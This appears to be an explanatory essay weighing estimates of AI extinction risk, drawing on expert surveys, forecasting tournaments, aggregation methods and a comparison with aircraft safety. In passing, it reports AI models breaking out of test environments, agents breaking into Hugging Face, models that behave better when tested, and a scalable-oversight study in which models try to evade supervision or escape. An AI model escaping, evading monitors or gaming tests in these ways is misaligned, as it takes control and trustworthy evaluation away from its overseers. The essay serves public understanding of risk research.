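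Kauk asked 241 AI language models the same question in November 2026. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. The models had probably learned from published surveys, so their answers should not count as 241 further opinions. Surveys, forecasters or experts were mentioned in 18% of their explanations. The models' agreement could mislead anyone who asks a chatbot how large the risk is, because human experts do not agree this closely.

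### Who answers, and who ignores the email

Most of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted never replied, and critics suspect that worried people were more likely to answer. Suppose that 15% of the people contacted responded, and that 40% of those respondents gave a chance of catastrophe of at least 10%. The true share among everyone contacted could then be anywhere from 6%, if all the others would have given less than 10%, to 91%, if they would all have given at least 10%. The response rate alone is therefore weak evidence of bias, which depends on whether people's views affected their decision to reply.

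Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, responded to such criticisms in an FAQ that AI Impacts published in October 2025. She explained that her team wrote to every author it could reach instead of choosing experts itself, kept the topic vague in the invitation and paid people to take part. This is a fairly strong answer, since people can't decide whether to take part based on a topic they don't know, though some could still have quit once they saw the questions. Kestin and Soares point out that choice of profession might bias the answers in the other direction, because people who think AI is very dangerous may decide not to build it.

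Other critics object to AI Impacts' questions. The group has a particular interest in existential risk, and asking for a probability of extinction doesn't let respondents say that something else worries them more. A team at University College London's Centre for Responsible Innovation instead asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" The team's paper, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that existential threat was not the main worry for most of them. This is compatible with the 5% median, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about something else. Grace also noted that UCL's response rate was only about 4%.

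### What individuals mean by their numbers

News reports more often quote individuals. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who called a risk of at least 10% "ridiculously high". *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists higher estimates from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Axios gives estimates from Geoffrey Hinton and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic.

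| Person | Date | Outcome | Time span and conditions | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | ten years | over 10% |
| Neel Nanda | 2026 | extinction | none reported | at least 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | August 2026 | extinction | none reported | 10–20% |
| Dario Amodei | 2023 | a catastrophic outcome | none reported | 10–25% |
| Geoffrey Irving | 2026 | extinction | none reported | about 50% |
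| Marcus Williams | September 2026 | extinction | three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |

Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, puts the chance of catastrophe at 99.99%, the top of the range. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, is near the bottom. He said that any figure is a wild guess but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

If the risk is the same every year, Williams's figure amounts to 33% a year, about thirty times Hubinger's. But Williams assumed that nobody would regulate AI or slow it down. Hubinger stated no such condition, so he may have allowed for the chance that someone will. The gap between their estimates could therefore come entirely from different assumptions about what governments will do, rather than different views of the technology.

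Experts who agree can also seem to disagree because they estimate the chances of different outcomes. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who guesses that a takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing extinction. Multiplying the two gives about a 9% chance of extinction. Shlegeris's takeover estimate would therefore make him sound much more worried than Hubinger, while the extinction estimate would make him sound about equally worried.

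People may also speak differently in public and in private. Jacob Coxon wrote, in a post that Zeteo reproduced, that many executives and senior researchers choose their words for the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. This is one former employee's impression and is hard to check. Any such difference would affect the anonymous surveys less than the interviews.

### Forecasters who argued for months

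A long discussion of a single question should bring people closer to agreement if they disagree only because they use different definitions or have not heard each other's arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute tried such discussions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI and other dangers. The institute rewarded them both for accurate forecasts and for arguments that persuaded others.

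The median AI expert's final estimate was a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster's was 0.38%. Neither group had persuaded the other much. Individual estimates differed far more than these medians. Seven participants answered exactly zero. Of the rest, one in twenty gave less than about 1 in a million, and one in twenty gave more than 37%.

The writer Scott Alexander later suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that they had too many other questions to discuss. By then the institute had run a longer discussion about AI alone, in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics for this study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, which the journal *Risk Analysis* published in 2025. The concerned participants were experts recommended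 by staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters.

Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept the human population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. This definition is narrower than the usual one because it excludes a future in which AI takes all power from humans but the economy thrives.

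The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing in writing and on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics had little to do with that reduction. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said it was because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

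Rosenberg and colleagues picked participants who disagreed strongly, so the gap between 20% and 0.12% doesn't measure how far apart experts and superforecasters usually are. The study is more useful for learning why informed people disagree.

The sceptics' low figure of 0.12% is still high by engineering standards. Spread evenly over the 77 years to 2100, it comes to about 1 in 64,000 a year, some 1,600 times Stuart Russell's looser limit for extinction. Several sceptics found their own estimates worrying. One wrote that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying were both "too damn high" and should lead to the same policies.

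### What did and did not explain the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explained little of the disagreement. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics left out at least one important point when they described the concerned group's position. The concerned group had begun its own account by saying that humanity would survive only if many things went right.

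Both groups also expected AI to become powerful. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The groups also differed little over AI's near-term economic effects, which often come up in public arguments about risk.

The sceptics and the concerned participants also did not disagree mainly about the next few years. The researchers looked for "cruxes", events that participants could check by 2030 and that would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer should narrow the gap between their estimates by only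 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

An example shows why even a good crux changes people's estimates so little. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 1% and gives a test a 20% chance of finding a dangerous ability. If the test finds it, the sceptic's estimate rises to 3.4%, and if not, it falls to 0.4%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two results average 1%. Even after the more alarming result, the sceptic's estimate is still far below 20%.

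The groups differed much more about what happens after AI becomes very capable. Rosenberg and colleagues list four points:

- how long AI will take to become far better than humans at everything that matters
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction
- whether it would still be hard for a very advanced AI to kill everyone
- how well society will respond to the danger

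The two groups differed most strikingly on the first of these. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics did not expect this until 2450. Their estimates were much closer for a wider range of bad outcomes over a longer period. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad. Many sceptics therefore thought that AI could well go badly wrong, but much later, or in a way that people would survive.

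The sceptics and the concerned group based their forecasts on different ideas of what is normal. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone is hard. The concerned group pointed out that many large mammals died out soon after humans arrived on most continents. Both historical patterns are real, and neither is obviously a better guide to AI.

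The concerned group also trusted theoretical arguments with several steps more, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments can predict the future. The choice of steps can greatly affect the answer. If a catastrophe needs five things to go wrong, each with a probability of 50%, its chance is 0.5<sup>5</sup>, or about 3%. If survival needs five things to go right, each with a probability of 80%, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 67%. Each of these numbers could seem plausible on its own.

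Readers of the study disagreed about which side bears the burden of proof. One said that the concerned group needs complicated arguments because it is predicting a break with history, whereas the sceptics can point out that no technology has ever killed everyone. Another replied that complicated predictions are usually wrong, and thought it a very bad sign that the argument had failed to persuade people chosen for good forecasting, who had less at stake than those who had built careers on it. That failure is a strong point against the view that the argument is obviously right. The appeal to history has the same gap that Tegmark and Bostrom found in the collider safety case, because anyone able to look back must have survived.

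### How the forecasts have turned out

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked forecasts on 38 of the tournament's shorter-range questions that by then had answers. It found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public but underestimated AI progress. For example, experts had given AI an 8.6% chance, and superforecasters 2.3%, of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and two companies' systems did so in July of that year.

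This result counts somewhat against the sceptics. Much of their disagreement with the concerned group was about how soon AI would far surpass humans, and progress has been faster than the sceptics expected. In the institute's 2026 survey, experts put the risk by 2100 five times higher if progress is rapid. But winning mathematics medals is little evidence of whether an AI would want to kill people or be able to. The two groups' overall scores were also equal, which gives no reason to trust one group's forecast for 2100 over the other's.

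The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their minds more than theory would. The models' breakouts from their test environments in 2026 seem to be such demonstrations. The breakouts don't settle the crux about METR, though, because it is easier for a model to gain access to another computer system than to survive there when people want to shut it down.

### Does knowing the arguments make people more worried?

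The sceptics in the 2023 study knew the arguments about AI risk well, but many AI researchers do not. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience, and 111 (about 10%) took part. Only 21% of them were at least fairly familiar with instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as avoiding being turned off. Another 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name.

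People who knew ideas from AI safety research were somewhat more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism about the risk may come from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it.

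The evidence for this is weak. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of 0.23 with rejecting the view that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. About 9% of the participants were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme. They knew the terms and were worried, so this small group could have produced much of the correlation. People may also read about AI safety because they are already worried.

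Field ran an experiment that could separate these explanations, randomly giving participants one of four short texts: three about the dangers of advanced technology and one ordinary news story about AI. Their opinions hardly changed. Reading for less than five minutes is a weak test, but the sceptics in the 2023 study also barely changed their views after spending about 80 hours on the subject. Some AI researchers may give low figures because they don't know the arguments, but this doesn't explain why people who have studied them also give low figures.

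The Harvard audience was easier to persuade. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates after the event and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Everyone had just listened to a speaker who expects superintelligence to kill us all, so some newcomers may have felt pressure to agree. The difference could also be partly due to chance, since there were only ten experts.

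Other people's opinions also had a strong influence in the 2023 study. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly reasonable, since a trusted colleague who changes position has probably learned something important. But this influence also means that people who work together and read the same essays do not reach their estimates independently, so a median of 25% from 59 leaders of one movement is much weaker evidence than the same median from 59 strangers.

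## Is a stated AI risk the same kind of number as a failure probability?

Evan Hubinger's 10% is a credence, while a passenger would take an engineer's 10% for a failure probability. It is easy to treat them as the same kind of number because both follow the same rules of arithmetic. How much the difference matters depends partly on how people use the number.

### Counting, calculating and judging

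People get probabilities in three main ways. An insurer counts accidents among similar drivers. When engineers have too few failures to count, they calculate the risk from the parts, as with the reactor's two pumps. When there is nothing to count and no accepted way to calculate, people can still judge from the evidence how likely something seems.

Most estimates combine these methods. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) use asteroids as an example in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Nobody has observed an impact large enough to threaten humanity, but thousands of small impacts show how frequency falls as size increases, and physics lets scientists extend the pattern to larger ones.

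| Hazard | Main basis of the estimate | Evidence that can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner crash | record of similar planes | millions of flight-hours every year |
| Damage to a reactor's core | calculation from the parts | three accidents in just over 20,000 reactor-years |
| Very large asteroid impact | record of small impacts, extended using physics | further small impacts |
| Extinction caused by AI | judgement | none that is direct |

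The asteroid method doesn't work for AI. Large and small asteroids obey the same physics, but we could learn little about much more capable AI systems from a trend in deaths caused by today's AI. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal expects such a trend to give a very low probability of extinction, but that estimate would apply only to current technology.

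Engineers use judgement too, for example when they decide how much margin to add for dangers they haven't thought of. But they rely on it for some parts of a system and can test many of the others, and a record like the shuttle's eventually exposes a bad estimate. A p(doom) is almost entirely judgement, and nobody can check it against a record like that.

### Randomness and ignorance

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, illustrates another difference with a die. You have seen three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank. You might put the chance of rolling a star at 1/3, because a third of the sides you have seen have one. You would also say 1/3 if you had seen all six sides and two had stars. But with the half-hidden die, the true chance could be anything from 1/6 to 4/6. Lohn calls the lower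 figure "Belief", the share the evidence supports, and the higher one "Plausibility", the share it doesn't rule out. He thinks most of the uncertainty about AI comes from ignorance, like not knowing what's on the hidden sides, rather than from randomness.

Suppose that 100 planes of the same model each have a 10% chance of crashing on their first flight because of random faults. About ten will crash. Now suppose instead that the engineers think there is a 10% chance that the design has a flaw that will bring down every plane. Either all 100 will crash or none will. Someone boarding a single plane faces a 10% risk in both cases and has the same reason to stay off, so the plane comparison isn't invalid merely because p(doom) expresses ignorance. But the case for waiting is stronger when the risk reflects ignorance, because the engineers might be able to find out whether the flaw exists, whereas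 no investigation can predict which planes will have random faults.

A single percentage doesn't show how much of it comes from ignorance. Lohn would ask experts separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. He then calculates the probability by dividing the strength of the evidence for catastrophe by the combined strength of both. An expert who says 25% could mean 0.25 for and 0.75 against, with no ignorance, or 0.001 for and 0.003 against, with 0.996 ignorance. A policymaker would want to know which the expert meant. But Lohn admits that his measures are also "attempts to quantify the unknowable", and an expert who has no good basis for 25% is unlikely to have one for 0.001 and 0.003.

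### The case against using p(doom)

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasts of extinction from AI are too unreliable for governments to use. They point out that if they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for their evidence. They look for evidence behind the AI estimates and find none that would convince a sceptic.

To estimate a probability from past cases, a forecaster needs a reference class, a set of similar events such as the accidents of drivers in one city. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths as reference classes for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. They accept that a reference class is never perfect, even for car insurance, but think that human extinction from AI is much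 further from any precedent than the events forecasters usually predict.

There is also no accepted theory of how AI and governments will develop from which to calculate the risk, so forecasters have to rely on judgement. Shendruk complains that when a well-known expert gives a p(doom), the expert's reputation has to stand in for data. Some people who take the risk seriously concede much of this. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes no standard method for calculating p(doom). Harford (2026) reports in *The problem with P(doom)* that Geoffrey Hinton, who has called such figures wild guesses, told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

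People often trust a forecaster because of their record. If events that someone gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, there is some reason to trust their next 10% forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a record is almost useless for very small risks. They imagine a perfect forecaster and a second who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1%. Being 95% sure that the perfect forecaster would score better would take about a hundred million forecasts from each under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

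These figures are so large mainly because the two forecasters in the example answer different questions, so one may get easier ones. If they answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough. No human forecaster is likely to answer that many, though an AI model could. The problem is also much less serious for the numbers in the plane comparison. If someone gives a 10% chance to each of 29 unrelated events that practically never happen, probably none of them will happen. If the 10% forecasts were right, the chance of that result would be less than 5%, since 0.9<sup>29</sup> is about 0.047. A forecaster's record can therefore show that they habitually inflate tiny risks to 10%.

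However, we can't tell from a forecaster's record on ordinary questions whether their skill carries over to predicting extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger on this point. For example, a good record on elections would not make us believe a forecaster who announced an alien landing.

They also suspect that scoring rules push estimates up. One popular rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% for something that then happens. They think this means an unsure forecaster should choose the top of their range, but the best answer under that rule is the average of the probabilities the forecaster considers possible, weighted by how likely each seems. Someone torn equally between 10% and 0.1% should say about 5%, which is well above the logarithmic midpoint of 1% but isn't an exaggeration. A better reason to suspect inflation is that worried people may be more likely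 to respond. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, acknowledges this possibility and adds that forecasters might have given better-calibrated estimates than its specialists.

### Why people use the numbers anyway

Narayanan and Kapoor object to using such forecasts to set public policy, but not to researchers making them or companies using them. They think a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a restriction on releasing AI models openly, which would definitely harm people who stand to benefit from those models.

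The usual reply is that a government that won't give a probability still acts as if it had one. Suppose it could halve the risk of extinction for £16 billion. If it values preventing a death at £2 million, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of £16 quadrillion, so halving the risk is worth the money if the risk is above 1 in 500,000. A government that refuses because of the cost is acting as if the risk were lower than that. It might have other reasons to refuse, such as doubting that the measure would work, and with AI such doubts are often reasonable. It could also look for policies that are useful whether the risk is large or negligible. But many policies, including a long halt to AI development, are justified only if the risk is fairly high.

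Individuals face the same problem. The mathematician Gowers says he put off studying the subject partly because he feared what it might oblige him to do. He wondered whether he could look his young grandson in the face if he came to believe there was a 30% chance that AI would kill everyone within five years and didn't make a big effort to reduce that risk. A vague sense that AI might be dangerous would not put the same pressure on him.

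Forecasters can also test some of the steps towards an extinction estimate, though not the estimate itself. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. This gives some reason to trust the experts more on how soon powerful AI will arrive, but less reason to trust them more on whether it will kill anyone. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the Forecasting Research Institute designed its 2022 tournament to test whether people who forecast well for 2024 also do so for 2030 and 2050. Those results will arrive over the coming decades, too late for most decisions about AI.

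The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a faster approach, a public dashboard on which AI models forecast a range of disasters. Some of these disasters are small enough that people could observe them and score the forecasts. Harford reports that the smallest are the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. He also reports that the models put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. Scoring forecasts of the smaller disasters could show whether the models forecast harm from AI well, but it is again doubtful whether skill at forecasting small events extends to extinction.

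Harford also doubts that an accurate number would help much. He describes a computer company that carefully forecast world demand for computing power. It hadn't thought seriously about whether that power would be in the mainframes it sold or in laptops and game consoles, so even with a perfect forecast it would not have known what to make. Similarly, a government that knew p(doom) exactly would still not know which dangers to guard against first. This is a good reason to want more information than p(doom), but not a reason to ignore p(doom), since the company would also have planned badly without any idea of demand.

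### The Compton constant

The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (May 2025) reported that Max Tegmark had calculated a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. He wanted AI companies to make similar calculations before releasing such a system, as physicists had done before the Trinity test, and said it was "not enough to say 'we feel good about it'".

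The calculation comes from *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark worked on with three students at MIT. The paper defines the Compton constant as the probability that superintelligent AI will escape human control. It examines one proposal for keeping control, in which a weaker AI that people trust supervises a stronger one that they don't. Once people trust the stronger one, it can supervise a still stronger one, and so on.

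They had existing AI models play four games in which one side tried to get past the other's supervision. They gave each side a chess-style rating in each game and measured how it rose with the model's general ability. From these trends, they estimated how often supervision would succeed if the strongest system were 400 points ahead of the original supervisor in general ability. In chess, a player 400 points behind can expect to win about one game in 11. Supervision in several stages counted as successful only if every stage succeeded.

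| Game | Supervision succeeds | Supervision fails |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a debate between two AI models | 51.7% | 48.3% |
| Finding the hidden culprit in a group | 13.5% | 86.5% |
| Finding a flaw planted in computer code | 10.0% | 90.0% |
| Preventing an escape in a role-played story | 9.4% | 90.6% |

The 90% figure in the news report probably comes from the last two games, since the paper's main argument gives no overall risk of 90%. The better result for debates is not very reassuring either, because a judge would be right half the time by guessing.

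The 90% therefore depends on several assumptions. The gap has to be 400 points, as the figure usually rises with the gap. The trends have to continue for AI models more capable than any in the experiment, and real supervision has to resemble the games. Any other safeguards must fail, and losing control must lead to a catastrophe. Engels and colleagues say that role-playing an escape is very different from escaping, and that their method would estimate the Compton constant only after researchers had applied it in more realistic settings. Their result is good evidence that this kind of supervision could fail often. As an estimate of the chance of extinction, it is not much better than a judgement, because somebody still has to judge all these assumptions.

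Their work does improve on most p(doom) estimates in one respect, by separating the risk of each attempt from the number of attempts. If developers repeatedly create systems that could escape, and each has a probability p of doing so, the chance of keeping control through n attempts is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, the same formula used for a reactor's lifetime risk. The chance of having lost control passes 50% after seven attempts if p is 10%, and after 69 if p is 1%. A government could therefore reduce the risk by making such attempts rarer as well as safer.

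Engels and colleagues named the constant after Compton and give his estimate as less than 3 in 100,000. That is ten times the figure in Pearl Buck's interview, though they call the story apocryphal.

Others have tried to calculate the risk by multiplying the probabilities of the steps that lead to it. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, gives a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI, but stresses that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. An invented example shows how this can be true even when the average risk is higher. Suppose three things must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, and we think each has a probability of either 5% or 80%, with both equally likely. If all three probabilities are 80%, the risk is 51%. In the other seven of the eight combinations, it is 3.2% or less, and the average across all eight is 7.7%.

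Someone who must decide now, without knowing which combination is the real one, faces a 7.7% risk, although Bates considers such averages misleading. The spread matters more for deciding whether to investigate first, because learning that even one of the three probabilities was 5% would cut the risk to 3.2% at most. In practice, the inputs to these models are themselves judgements. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, is largely a list of open questions that researchers would need to answer before they could calculate the risks of advanced AI rigorously.

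### Combining the experts' opinions

Because experts disagree so much, readers may want to average their estimates. If half of a panel says 10% and the other half says 0.1%, the arithmetic mean is about 5%.

Many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so 10% becomes 1/9 and 0.1% becomes 1/999. Multiplying the two and taking the square root gives

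√(1/9 × 1/999) ≈ 0.0105,

which is a probability of about 1%. The same panel therefore thinks the risk is 5% or 1%, depending on the method. For the two groups in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, with medians of 20% and 0.12%, the results are 10% and 1.7%.

Each method suits a different view of the disagreement. If one half of the panel is right and we don't know which, the risk is the ordinary mean, 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 0.1%. If everyone has looked at the same evidence and made errors that are about equally large in both directions on a scale of odds, the geometric mean is more sensible. Unlike the ordinary mean, it also gives the same result whether the panel members take new evidence into account before or after combining their estimates.

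But the geometric mean is very sensitive to tiny probabilities. If the optimistic half says one in a million instead of 0.1%, the ordinary mean stays at 5%, while the geometric mean falls to 0.03%. A single answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever everyone else says. Seven participants in the 2022 tournament gave that answer, and it would be unreasonable to let any one of them overrule the rest.

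Both methods assume that the experts are judging much the same evidence. If each has independent evidence, the combined figure can lie outside the range of their estimates. Lohn considers two experts who say 15% and 20%. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, the combined support for a catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8, or 32%. If they represent evidence against a catastrophe, one standard rule gives 4.2% and another gives 3%.

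The 4.2% comes from assuming that both experts started at 50% and found independent reasons to lower their estimates. If they had both started at 1% and found independent reasons to raise them, the same two answers would combine to 81%. Combining such estimates properly requires knowing how the experts reached them.

In practice, AI experts share much of their evidence, which makes some kind of average more suitable. An average reduces errors that differ from person to person but keeps those that everyone shares, so Shendruk is right that combining baseless numbers gives another baseless number. Language models are an extreme case because they probably repeat published estimates. Kauk found that estimates from models released from March 2026 onwards were even closer together than those from earlier models.

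### How low would the estimates have to be?

A risk-assessment researcher, commenting on the newsletter of the AI critic Gary Marcus, suggests deciding what level of risk would change a decision before estimating the risk, since p(doom) matters only in relation to particular decisions. If the panel's estimates cover ten years, the mean of 5% is about 0.5% a year and the geometric mean of 1% is about 0.1% a year. The choice of average does not affect the conclusion, because both exceed the British limit of 0.01% a year for a member of the public, by factors of about 50 and 10. They also exceed Stuart Russell's looser limit for extinction, by factors of about 500,000 and 100,000.

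Suppose some of the panel still put the ten-year risk at 10%. The table shows how low the others' estimates would have to be for the combined estimate to meet each limit.

| Limit | Total over ten years | Ordinary mean: largest share saying 10%, if all others say zero | Geometric mean: what the other half must say, if half say 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| British "unacceptable" level | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 110,000 |
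| British "broadly acceptable" level | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1.1 billion |
| Russell's looser limit | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a million | 1 in 11 trillion |

Someone who uses the ordinary mean would have to be 99% sure that the true risk is zero, and not the 10% some experts give, just to reach the top of the British tolerable band. Doubting the experts is therefore not enough to bring AI within engineering limits. That would take strong evidence that the risk is very small, and the lack of reference classes and theories makes such evidence hard to find too.

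The plane comparison sets a less demanding standard, because passengers already accept some risk. A person who flies 100 hours a year for ten years, on planes that just meet the target of one catastrophic system fault per 10 million hours, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying from such a fault. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the sceptics' median estimate of AI risk in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues is about 1 in 6,400 per decade, or about one and a half times the frequent flyer's risk. By that estimate, AI is about as dangerous to an individual as frequent flying, so the question "Would you still board?" is much less persuasive to someone who accepts it. They might still object that an AI catastrophe, unlike a plane crash, could kill everyone, including people who chose not to take the risk.

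## How is building advanced AI unlike boarding a plane?

People who accept a 10% estimate of the risk can still reject the plane comparison if building AI differs from boarding a plane in ways that matter to the decision. The comparison is too harsh on AI if those differences make building it more reasonable than boarding a plane with the same risk, and too mild if they make it less reasonable.

### The plane already exists

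A passenger boards a plane that has already been built, whereas nobody has built superintelligence. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that AI systems at the time could not make humanity lose control of them. They would first have to become much better at planning on their own over long periods, hiding what they do, evading oversight and resisting attempts to shut them down.

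The plane comparison is too harsh in one respect, because a 10% estimate for a machine that nobody has designed is partly a forecast of how well engineers will do their work, and they can still do it better. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk depends on how carefully developers train models, inspect them and hold them back, so building AI is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the right choices could make the risk very small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubts that careful companies could do this quickly. Lifland (2026) writes for the group in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that it would take many years of slower development.

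Without a design, engineers also lack the usual evidence of safety, because they can't draw a fault tree for a machine whose parts they don't know. This difference from a plane is therefore a reason to continue research, but not a reason to accept a 10% risk when the machine is ready.

Some researchers don't expect advanced AI ever to be built. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in an AI Impacts survey. In *Scientific American*'s "AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks", he said that some questions required him to assume that people will build a machine able to outperform humans at every task. If there is a 50% chance that they will, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if they do, the overall risk is 5%, but the 10% is the relevant figure for deciding whether to build the machine.

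### The engineers may not be its engineers

The 2023 version of the comparison treats survey respondents as the plane's engineers, but most of them do not build the most advanced systems. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which over half put the risk of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more. The comparison is too harsh if it treats these academics as having the same authority as Boeing's engineers.

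This matters less now that people inside AI companies give similar warnings. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

But even these insiders know less about their product than aircraft engineers know about theirs. Developers choose the data and the training method, but training sets billions of numbers inside the model that researchers can only partly interpret. Before the Challenger launch, Roger Boisjoly could name the part he expected to fail and the weather that would make it fail. Nobody can be that specific about how superintelligence would fail. The true risk could therefore be well above or well below the insiders' estimates, which makes the comparison less precise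 but not clearly too harsh or too mild.

### Everyone is on board

Because an AI catastrophe could also kill the people who refused to take the risk, the comparison is too mild here.

If advanced AI caused human extinction, its builders would die too. This might reassure people, just as seeing a plane's designers board might reassure its passengers. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives reasons not to be reassured. Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer, died in 1930 when one of his experimental engines exploded. Thomas Midgley gave himself lead poisoning with the lead he insisted was safe.

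A builder's own life is also a very small part of what is at stake. Suppose an engineer could lower the probability of extinction by one in a million by resigning. That would save 8,000 lives in expectation, but it would raise the engineer's own chance of survival by only one in a million, and few people would give up a large salary for that. So an engineer who values his own life highly may still take far too much risk with other people's lives.

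### There may be no second attempt

Airliners are safe partly because investigators have learned from crashes. Nobody would be left to learn from an extinction, so comparing advanced AI to a plane understates the danger. *Making Sense of the Death Race* compares AI companies to a contractor who has never built a bridge and says the chance of hitting obstacles is 20% at worst. Nobody would trust that figure, even though others have built thousands of bridges. Engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over 50 years.

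Developers can still learn from failures that people survive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei says that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because trying to make powerful AI safe by studying the models of the time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models resemble the dangerous ones closely enough for researchers to learn a great deal from them. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Amodei wants every company to act as if this had happened to it.

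Aircraft failures are easier to learn from, however, because an AI model that can tell when people are testing it may behave better during the test, while a wing bends the same amount whether or not anyone is measuring it. People can also survive a failure and draw the wrong lesson from it. NASA officials treated each safe return of a space shuttle with damaged O-rings as evidence that the damage was acceptable.

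### Many releases, or one sudden step

Boarding a plane is a single decision, because passengers can't get off mid-flight. AI companies release one model after another, and they can test each before building the next. If the danger grows gradually, the comparison is too harsh, because people could accept the next model and still refuse a later one.

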